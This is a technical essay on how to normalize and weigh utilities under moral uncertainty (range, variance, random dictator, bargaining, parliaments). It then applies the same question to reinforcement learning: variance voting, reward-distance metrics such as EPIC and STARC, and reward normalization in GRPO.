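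The answer still depends on which outcomes are considered possible. If plinths can have any side up to L metres, x has a range of L and x² a range of L², so the exchange rate is L and the best compromise has a side of L/2. An agent who considers sides of up to ten metres possible should therefore want a five-metre plinth. Variance normalization scales in the same way, but its measure could give enormous plinths very little weight, whereas range normalization gives even a single far-fetched outcome full weight.

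An unbounded function has no finite range to divide by. If we treat division by infinity as zero, the total view has no influence, however much credence it has. Limiting the population to M gives it some influence, but the amount depends on M. In the earlier choice between 10 people for certain and a coin toss for 5 or 100, an agent with equal credence in the total and bounded views tosses the coin if M is below 8,500 and takes the 10 people if M is above it. When we normalized by variance under a uniform measure, she switched at about 1,100.

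*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the best-known objection to range normalization. Under this method, Sophie's 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying outweighs her 99% credence in bounded utilitarianism. One lie counts as much as 20 billion lives, so she may lie to save her family of four only if her credence in absolutism is below one in five billion.

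Lockhart's own version avoids this result because it equalizes the ranges within each decision. Sophie's two options are then one unit apart under both theories, so with 99% credence in utilitarianism she lies. But normalizing within each decision can lead to the cyclic choices described earlier, and it lets an option that nobody would choose affect the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate the second problem with a grant-maker, Abdullah. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans:

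| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal credence in both theories. Without the rat experiments, both theories have a range of 10, and eradicating the disease comes first. Including the experiments raises the first theory's range to 70, so normalization shrinks the differences between its other options, and cash transfers narrowly come first. Variance normalization with equal weights gives the same reversal.

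One remedy is to normalize only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved according to one theory without becoming worse according to another. The rat experiments are not on the frontier, so both ranges return to 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this remedy for variances too, but a variance over a continuous frontier would again need a measure, which a range does not.

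### Random policies and random dictators

Armstrong long preferred to normalize utilities by equalizing the gap between the best policy and a random one. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* explains why he came to doubt the random policy as a baseline. If an agent does A by outputting the string "A", B′ by outputting "B′", and nothing otherwise, random typing would produce A more often than B′ merely because "A" is shorter. Choosing at random among outcomes avoids this, but then adding an option equivalent to A changes the baseline.

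Branching causes a similar problem. Suppose option A leads to twenty further choices and option B leads to none. A random policy gives B a probability of 1/21 if all twenty-one endings are equally likely, or 1/2 if A and B are equally likely. Suppose also that one utility function assigns 1 to B and 0 to everything else, and a second does the reverse. With a probability of 1/21, the gaps between mean and best are 20/21 for the first function and 1/21 for the second, so after normalization a unit of the second counts for twenty units of the first. With a probability of 1/2, the units count equally.

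Armstrong adds that infinite option sets cause trouble for random policies. In the plinth example, with u = x, v = −x² and equal credences, the random baseline makes the best side 0.33 m under a uniform measure over side lengths, but under a uniform measure over volumes the agent wants the largest plinth available. Variance normalization gave 0.52 and 0.68 m, so the random baseline is much more sensitive to the choice of measure.

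His deepest objection is that a random policy includes actions that none of the candidate utility functions would recommend. He therefore replaces it with a random dictator, who picks one of the functions with probability equal to its credence and follows the policy that is best for it. Let πᵢ be the best policy for uᵢ, and pᵢ the credence in uᵢ. Under the random dictator, uᵢ has the expected value

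Rᵢ = p₁uᵢ(π₁) + p₂uᵢ(π₂) + …

The agent divides each uᵢ by uᵢ(πᵢ) − Rᵢ, then maximizes the credence-weighted sum of the normalized utilities. The probabilities in this formula are credences over utility functions, which the agent needed anyway. Copying options, renaming them or adding irrelevant details doesn't change the result, and neither does splitting one utility function into two identical ones that share its credence.

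With two functions the calculation is short. Let a be the amount by which u prefers its own best policy to v's, and b the corresponding amount for v. If the credence in u is p, the gaps are

for u: a − pa = (1 − p)a

for v: b − (1 − p)b = pb,

and the agent maximizes

[p/(1 − p)]·(u/a) + [(1 − p)/p]·(v/b).

Multiplying by p(1 − p) doesn't change the ranking and gives p²·(u/a) + (1 − p)²·(v/b), where the credences are squared. Armstrong concedes this double counting. A function with more credence is closer to satisfied under the random dictator, so the agent divides it by a smaller number and then also multiplies it by its larger credence. If u has 90% credence, it gets 81 times the weight of v instead of 9 times.

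For the plinth, a and b are both 1. With equal credences, the best side length is 0.5 m, as it is under range normalization. If the credence in u is 40%, counting credences once gives 0.33 m and the random dictator gives 0.22 m. At 60%, they give 0.75 m and a full-size plinth, respectively.

Armstrong reports that the obvious repairs have problems with continuity. One repair compares each function's best policy with a random dictator chosen only from the other functions. With two functions, the gaps are then a and b, so credences count once. But if u has 50% credence, splitting it into two identical functions with 25% each raises its total weight by half, so the answer depends on how finely the agent divides up her theories.

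The method ignores options that no theory recommends. In the simplified trolley case, no theory recommends doomsday, so it has no effect, and the agent diverts the trolley whenever her credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Variance normalization with equal weights on the three options required a credence of 96%.

The problem is worse when all the best policies for the other functions are also best for uᵢ, because its gap is then zero. Armstrong accepts that the agent must then choose a policy that is best for uᵢ and use the other functions only to decide among those. A small gap can give uᵢ just as much influence. Suppose two theories have 49.5% credence each, and each assigns 1 to its own best option, 0.9 to a compromise, and 0 to the other theories' best options. A third theory, with 1% credence, assigns 1 to its own best option, 0.999 to the other two theories' best options, and 0.5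 to the compromise. Its gap is about 0.001, so normalization multiplies the compromise's shortfall under this theory by about 1,000. The agent therefore rejects the compromise, even though theories with 99% of the credence value it at 0.9.

The total view causes no difficulty as long as it has a best available policy. If she can create any number of people, no policy is best on that view, and the method gives no answer.

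### Bargaining between theories

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems in 1950 that ignores the scale of each party's utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of it to moral theories, with credences as bargaining weights. The agent maximizes

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ · (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ · …

where dᵢ is the value to theory i of the disagreement point, the result if no bargain is reached. She considers only options that are at least as good as this for every theory. Multiplying u₁ by 10 multiplies d₁ by 10 too, so the product grows by the same factor for every option and the ranking stays the same. Added constants cancel. No exchange rate or measure is needed.

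When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Theories don't literally bargain, so the agent has to choose a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three candidates, and for the plinth with equal credences they lead to different choices:

- If each theory gets its worst value, the agent maximizes x(1 − x²), and the best side is 0.58 m.
- If the point is a random dictator, she maximizes (x − ½)(½ − x²), and the best side is 0.61 m.
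- If the point is doing nothing, any plinth is worse than that for v, so she has no plinth at all.

Unwanted options can also affect the result through the disagreement point. If this point consists of the worst values among all four of Abdullah's proposals, the solution is cash transfers. If it consists of the worst values on the Pareto frontier, the solution is disease eradication. The same reversal occurs under range normalization, and it has the same remedy.

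If the disagreement point uses the worst values on Sophie's own menu, bargaining gives a lottery in which she lies with probability 99% and tells the truth with probability 1%. If it uses the worst conceivable values, she tells the truth for certain. Relative to ten billion lives of agony, utilitarianism has already gained so much that four more lives barely raise the product, whereas honesty is all the absolutist theory could gain. Bargaining from that disagreement point therefore does not protect against the 1% theory.

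The model also assumes that the available utilities are bounded. Suppose an agent divides her credence between the total view and a rival view that values a world of N people at 1/N, and the disagreement point gives each view its worst value. If she has 40% credence in the total view and no lotteries are available, she creates three people. Variance normalization gave no answer for such a menu. But the bargaining model allows lotteries, and a tiny chance of an enormous population can raise expected value on the total view without limit while hardly lowering it on the rival view. The product then has no maximum, however low her credence in the total view.

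A further problem is how to divide life into decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Their values for the four combinations are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
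| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she treats the two choices separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one choice, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which has a value of 9 under both. This follows each theory on the issue where it assigns higher stakes. A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate gives the same answer either way, provided that the values of the two choices add up.

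Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness. They also object that the Nash solution makes an agent indifferent between dividing a donation between two causes and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum. People who want to divide their donations would rarely accept the coin toss instead.

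### Parliaments and shares of resources

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option will win with probability equal to its share of the votes, though in fact the option with the most votes wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a minority. It also supplies a disagreement point, because if negotiations fail and every delegate votes for their favourite option, the lottery they expect is a random dictatorship.

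A theory cannot gain delegates by assigning enormous values to outcomes, so theories with little credence cannot easily dominate the parliament. But the agent has to work out what the delegates would agree on. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, and the rest is divided among three theories that all count against the pie. Newberry and Ord judge that the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, though few would rank it first. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about hypothetical delegates, and different rules of debate could change it.

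Like narrow normalization, the parliament can choose in cycles. Considering all of a lifetime's decisions in one session would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, and they admit that specifying it fully may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

Some of the other methods correspond to simpler parliaments. Range normalization, for example, corresponds to an election in which delegates cannot bargain and honestly score the options, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1.

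More recently, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the intuition that someone with 30% credence in a theory should use 30% of her money as it recommends. This requires no comparison between theories. However, it gives no guidance on whether to push a man in front of a trolley, because that act can't be divided, and it can be wasteful even with money. An agent torn between total utilitarianism and the view that birth is bad might give half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, so that the two cancel out, even though both theories rank buying bed nets against malaria higher.

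Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let representatives of the theories coordinate. In one of their cases, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and dividing the bricks between the shafts saves none. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe:

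| Action | Equal status | Canaries at a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 |

If the disagreement point is the result of dividing the bricks and the credences are equal, the Nash solution is the action for which the two values have the largest product. The product is 100 for each of the first two actions and 162 for the third, so the agent blocks neither shaft. A disagreement point based on resources seems less arbitrary than the worst conceivable outcome, because the agent controls the bricks. But it is harder to say what resources she controls when the question is whether to lie.

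### One dollar for every theory

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed that an extra dollar should have the same value on every theory. The exchange rate then depends on what the agent could do with a little more money, and remote possibilities such as doomsday have no effect. Only the value of a small change matters, so the total view needs no upper limit on population. The exchange rate also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate. If making a plinth slightly larger gains one unit of u for every two units of v lost, that ratio is the same whether we measure the change by side length or by volume.

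This fixes the exchange rate at one case, and we have seen that different cases give different rates. For the plinth, if the agent equalizes the value of a small change at the current side x₀, the exchange rate is 2x₀. With equal credences, the best side is half of that, x₀. So whatever plinth the gallery already has is the best one, because the method makes the gain and loss from any small change to it cancel.

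Using money as the common unit avoids this particular result, since more money is better on both theories. But money is of little use on some theories. Suppose utilitarianism can save a life for $5,000, while on the absolutist theory the best use of a dollar prevents one lie with probability one in a billion. One lie is then worth a billion dollars, or 200,000 lives, and Sophie must again tell the truth. The commenter suggested using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars, and thought that a theory on which more resources achieve nothing would do little harm because it would give no reason to spend any. That may hold for dividing a budget, but the absolutist theory would require Sophie to sacrifice her family rather than money.

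The commenter also found a more serious flaw. Suppose an agent divides $100 between two causes, and each theory values its own cause at the logarithm of the amount spent on it. She has 60% credence in the first theory and starts from an equal division. If she equalizes the value of an extra dollar at that division, she moves to a 60–40 division. The first theory now gains less from an extra dollar, so renormalizing increases its weight and moves her to 69–31, then 77–23. As she repeats this, the second cause's share approaches zero. She can prevent this by normalizing only once, but then the date on which she does so affects all her later decisions. The commenter concluded that the method was still reasonable for learning a person's values but not for moral uncertainty.

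### Hypotheses that share a unit

In 2020 the philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr proposed doing without comparisons between theories. On her account, an agent assigns credences to hypotheses about the objective values of the available options. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, the agent can calculate each option's expected value without normalization.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that this moves the problem to the choice of hypotheses. In Aboodi's example, a man called Extani\* cannot decide whether to eat fish. He finds a blog in which Peter Singer recommends maximizing a function F₁, and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends maximizing F₂. He considers only the two functions, not the theories behind them, but he still has no reason to believe that F₁ and F₂ have the same unit.

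Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering hardly matters, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, avoiding the fish is still −1, because her frustrated craving is just as bad, but eating it is −6. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she should avoid the fish. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses using the same unit. Aboodi points out that it would be equally justified if she thought of the hypotheses as theories, so the justification does not depend on avoiding theories.

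This diagnosis seems right, and it shows how close Carr's method is to the dollar method, since Inti's craving is a shared good that fixes the scale. With that scale, she needs more than 71% credence in the first hypothesis to eat the fish. If the second hypothesis's utilities were scaled down to a tenth, with the same preference ordering, 20% would be enough. Her intuitions about the craving rule out the smaller scale, but an agent torn between two experts has no such intuitions.

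A shared unit also doesn't give theories equal influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. If she measures all suffering on one scale, a credence well below one in a million that insects can suffer could lead her to devote her life to them. Some people would accept this as the correct response to the stakes, but anyone who adopted variance normalization to prevent such results would have to normalize again.

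### What each method needs

In the table, "extra input" means whatever the agent needs besides her credences, the utility functions and the options.

| Method | Extra input | Unbounded utilities | Sensitivity to description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance normalization | Reference measure | Needs a finite variance | Coordinates and irrelevant details, if they determine the measure |
| Range normalization | None | Fails | None for a fixed set of outcomes, but one new extreme can matter |
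| Gap from random to best policy | Measure over policies | Needs a finite mean and a best policy | Coordinates, copies and branching |
| Random dictator | None | Needs a best policy for each function | None for a fixed set of policies |
| Nash bargaining | Disagreement point | Fails if lotteries can raise a utility without limit | How decisions are bundled |
| Moral parliament | Rules for debate and voting | Large values bring no extra delegates | How decisions are bundled |
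| Bargaining from shares of resources | Account of what the agent controls | Large values bring no larger share | How resources are counted |
| Equal value of a dollar | Shared good and a starting point | Needs a finite, nonzero value for a small change | Choice of good and date |
| Carr's hypotheses | Common unit for all hypotheses | No normalization needed, but large values can dominate | Which judgement fixes the unit |

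A better method may not avoid all these problems. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to ordinary uncertainty must let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate, refuse some gambles in which a slightly smaller chance of success brings a vastly larger prize, or violate transitivity across choices. They regard the parliament's cycles as almost unavoidable for a method that resists domination by theories with little credence.

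## Reference distributions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total reward. Designers who have several goals often write a reward function for each, and then they need weights to add the rewards together.

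In practice, engineers usually calculate means and variances from samples of what some policy does, so the reference measure depends on that policy. The possible outcomes often form a finite list, so in principle they could be weighted equally, but this can produce extreme values. For example, if a language model writes answers of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers, nearly all of them gibberish. Under equal weights, a reward for correct answers would be zero almost everywhere, so its standard deviation would be tiny, and dividing by it would give each correct answer an enormous value.

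### Variance voting

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman brought variance normalization into reinforcement learning with *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which they presented in its final form in 2021. They call the method variance voting. For each moral theory i, let Qᵢ(s,a) be the total value that theory i expects after action a in state s, if the agent then follows the compromise policy that combines all the theories. Let μᵢ(s) be the mean of Qᵢ(s,a) over the k available actions. The variance for theory i is

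σᵢ² = average over states s of (1/k) Σ (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s))²,

where the sum runs over the actions. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of (Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s))/σᵢ.

Actions get equal weight here, which is easy to arrange because the agent moves on a small grid and has only four actions. Each state's weight is proportional to how often the agent visits it under its current policy. This weighting resembles the version of broad normalization that averages over menus, but it uses the agent's own experience instead of a fundamental prior.

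The grids represent trolley problems with between 1 and 10 people on the track. Multiplying the deontological theory's values by ten made no difference, as the method guarantees. The agent diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people at risk rose. Ecoffet and Lehman compared this method with a system that gives each theory a fixed budget of votes. In the basic trolley problem, that system always followed the theory with more credence, regardless of how many people were on the track.

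The cases the agent meets in training affect how readily it diverts the trolley. In a simplified version, each episode offers one choice between harming one person and letting the trolley hit X people. Utilitarianism puts the options X − 1 units apart, and deontology puts them one unit apart. If X is uniform between 1 and 10, the mean of (X − 1)² is 27, so one unit of deontology counts for √27, or about 5.2, units of utilitarianism. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if X is above 6.2. If X ranged up to 100 in training, the threshold would be 58.

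The variances also depend on the policy, which depends on the credences. The exchange rate between two theories can therefore change when the agent becomes more confident in one of them. Ecoffet and Lehman trained an extra network to predict the variances for any set of credences.

They also constructed a case in which the method never settles on a choice. At a junction, two theories with equal credence each prefer their own turning by 100 units. Each turning leads to a second choice, where the theories agree on the better option. After theory 2's preferred turning, the options differ by 4 units on theory 1 and by 20 on theory 2. If the agent goes that way, the variance averaged over the two choices is 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2. Theory 2 has the larger standard deviation and so gets less weight, which means the agent should take the other turning. The second choice there is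 the mirror image, so an agent that goes that way should switch back.

The agent choosing between careers as a surgeon and a diplomat had the same problem, because her exchange rate depended on her own choice. A policy that takes each turning half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that a different training method would find it. In their trolley experiments, the variances did settle.

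### Comparing learned rewards

Researchers often learn a reward function from human feedback and want to know how close it is to the intended one. They must remove each function's arbitrary scale before comparing the two, just as they would before adding them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this purpose in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

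Like rescaling, potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. To shape a reward, one chooses a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. The bonus for entering a state is cancelled by the charge for leaving it. EPIC removes shaping by replacing R(s,a,s′) with

R(s,a,s′) + mean of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

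where S, S′ and A are independent draws from chosen distributions over states and actions. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a "coverage distribution" of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is half the root mean square difference between the rewards after shifting and rescaling each to have mean 0 and variance 1. EPIC therefore uses variance normalization, with the coverage distribution as its reference measure.

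Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of coverage distribution matters in a maze, using steps from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward function | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
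| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| "Mirage" | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances vary by less than a factor of two and the ranking never changes. Mirage is a reward designed to break the method. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The expert hardly ever goes there, so Mirage looks identical to the true reward under the expert's distribution. Under the mixture, its distance from the true reward is about 8,000 times larger. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

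These results are encouraging for ordinary differences between rewards, but they don't protect against differences where the coverage distribution has little weight. Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to K, a factor large enough that the best policies never make any step more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution does. A uniform distribution keeps K finite, but with 1,000 states and 10 actions, K could be as high as ten million. They therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, though someone must still judge which steps are plausible.

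*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also objects that because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are unreliable. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses information about which steps are possible.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances between reward functions. One first removes from each reward the shaping and other differences that never affect the ranking of policies, then divides the result by its norm, and then measures the distance between the normalized rewards. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, for example by the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). An unweighted L2 norm counts every step equally, while a weighted one needs a reference measure.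 The norm can also be the gap in expected return between the best and worst policies, which amounts to range normalization over policies.

With finitely many states and actions, all the distances in the family agree up to constant factors, and a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case losses. The choice of norm is therefore not critical in principle for deciding whether two rewards are practically equivalent. Constant factors matter much more for exchange rates. The L1 norm of a list of n numbers is between 1 and √n times its L2 norm, so switching norms could change an exchange rate by a factor of up to √n, which is 1,000 for a million state-action pairs.

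The choice also matters in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and measured how well 223 distances correlated with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The original EPIC had a correlation of 0.778. One of their own distances reached 0.856 with L2 norms and 0.873 with L1 norms. A distance that combined EPIC's adjustment for shaping with norms based on the largest single value had a correlation of only 0.052. In a continuous task, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90, although their true distance is 0. The estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71, so the ordering was still informative.

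### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a standard method for training language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives each answer a reward R, often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. Each answer gets an "advantage",

(R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

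With a single reward, dividing by the standard deviation determines how much each prompt counts relative to the others. This is a form of narrow normalization, because the scale comes only from the answers to the present prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where nearly all the answers get the same reward. They call this a question-level difficulty bias and note that normalizing over a whole batch of prompts is more common. Their version, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

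Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect exactly. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

which is 0.50 for four correct answers out of eight and 0.33 for one out of eight. They prove that a GRPO update from one prompt equals σ times the contrast between the correct and incorrect answers. Without the division, it is σ² times that contrast. For equal contrasts, an evenly split group therefore has 2.3 times the effect of a 7–1 group under Dr. GRPO, and 1.5 times under GRPO.

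Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the difference in effect between an evenly split group and a 7–1 group, but the evenly split group still has more effect overall. A common form of the objection overlooks this. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the formula gives the most emphasis to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single odd answer in a 7–1 group, whose advantage has a magnitude of 2.6, compared with 1 for each answer in an even split, but it is not true of the group as a whole.

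For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the objective on each prompt from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, so a gain of one percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% as at 50%. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, very easy and very hard problems provide 24.7% of the training signal with the division, compared with 13.9% without it.

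Whether this is a defect depends on what the designers want. In Bay and Yearick's training run on 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. In the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter incorrect answers. But Dr. GRPO also omits a division by answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

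The division can also change where training settles when an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group, as with a diversity bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that it can shift the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. A trained nine-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight.

### Several rewards in one group

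Designers who use several rewards have often added them up and applied GRPO to the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that this favours the reward with the highest variance, which can lead a model to pursue that reward at the expense of the others. The paper instead normalizes the variance of each reward before adding them, using the sampled answers as the reference measure. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalize each reward separately within each group of sampled answers.

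Suppose a model writes eight answers, of which four earn reward A and one earns reward B. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.33, so normalizing each reward separately makes B count 1.5 times as much as A. If the answer that earns B doesn't earn A, its normalized total is 1.65, while an answer that earns only A gets 0.62, although their totals were equal before normalization. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies separate normalization to image captioning, points out that equal weighted totals no longer imply equal advantages.

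The exchange rate then shifts as the model improves:

| Answers earning A | Answers earning B | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Weight of B relative to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.48 | A has no effect |

B starts with the larger weight and ends with the smaller one, though the designers' aims haven't changed. The exchange rate between the same two rewards would also differ between models with different abilities.

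Group size matters too, because a small sample estimates the reference measure poorly when a reward is rare. Suppose rewards A and B are each 0 or 1, and the model earns A half the time and B 1% of the time. Over all the answers it might give, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.10, so B should count five times as much as A. In a group of eight, B can count at most about 1.5 times as much, and it has no effect in the roughly 92% of groups where no answer earns it. In a group of 64 with 32 answers earning A and one earning B, B counts four times as much.

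Liu, Dong and colleagues report better results from normalizing each reward separately. They trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the correct format. Over five runs, the model trained with separate normalization averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% when GRPO normalized the sum of the rewards. When they used the sum without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format. So omitting the division, as Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend for a single reward, may be risky with several rewards, although only one small model was tested in this comparison.

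Normalizing each reward separately did not make the designers' weights reliable. In mathematics training, Liu, Dong and colleagues combined a reward for correct answers with one for staying under a length limit. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to learn than the correctness reward.

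The normalization may also contribute. If 15 of 16 answers meet the limit, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the one long answer gets −3.9 for length. Halving the weight of the length reward still leaves −1.9, while if half the answers are correct, each gets only 1 or −1 for correctness. This can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO on the sum behaved similarly. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and rescaling the original rewards could not have set that priority. For a model with seven billion parameters, this change raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

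Another problem is that normalization magnifies small differences in a reward that barely varies. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) follows GDPO in normalizing each reward separately, and adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to stabilize rewards that are nearly constant within a group. But if eight quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.001 and ε is 10⁻⁶, dividing still magnifies their differences about a thousandfold. A larger ε would prevent this, but the weight of a reward would then depend on its units again.

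Despite these problems, sampling avoids several of the difficulties with continuous and infinite spaces. Eight finite rewards always have a finite variance, and relabelling the answers doesn't change it. Engineers can also test an exchange rate by measuring the trained model's performance, which someone weighing two moral theories cannot do. Engineers don't need to give the rewards equal influence, because the rewards are usually parts of one goal rather than competing accounts of it.

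Designers could stop the exchange rate from drifting by measuring the standard deviations once, under the initial model, and using those values throughout training. In the example, B would then always count 1.5 times as much as A. But the rate would still depend on what the initial model happened to be good at, and a reward that the model never earned in the sample would have a standard deviation of zero.
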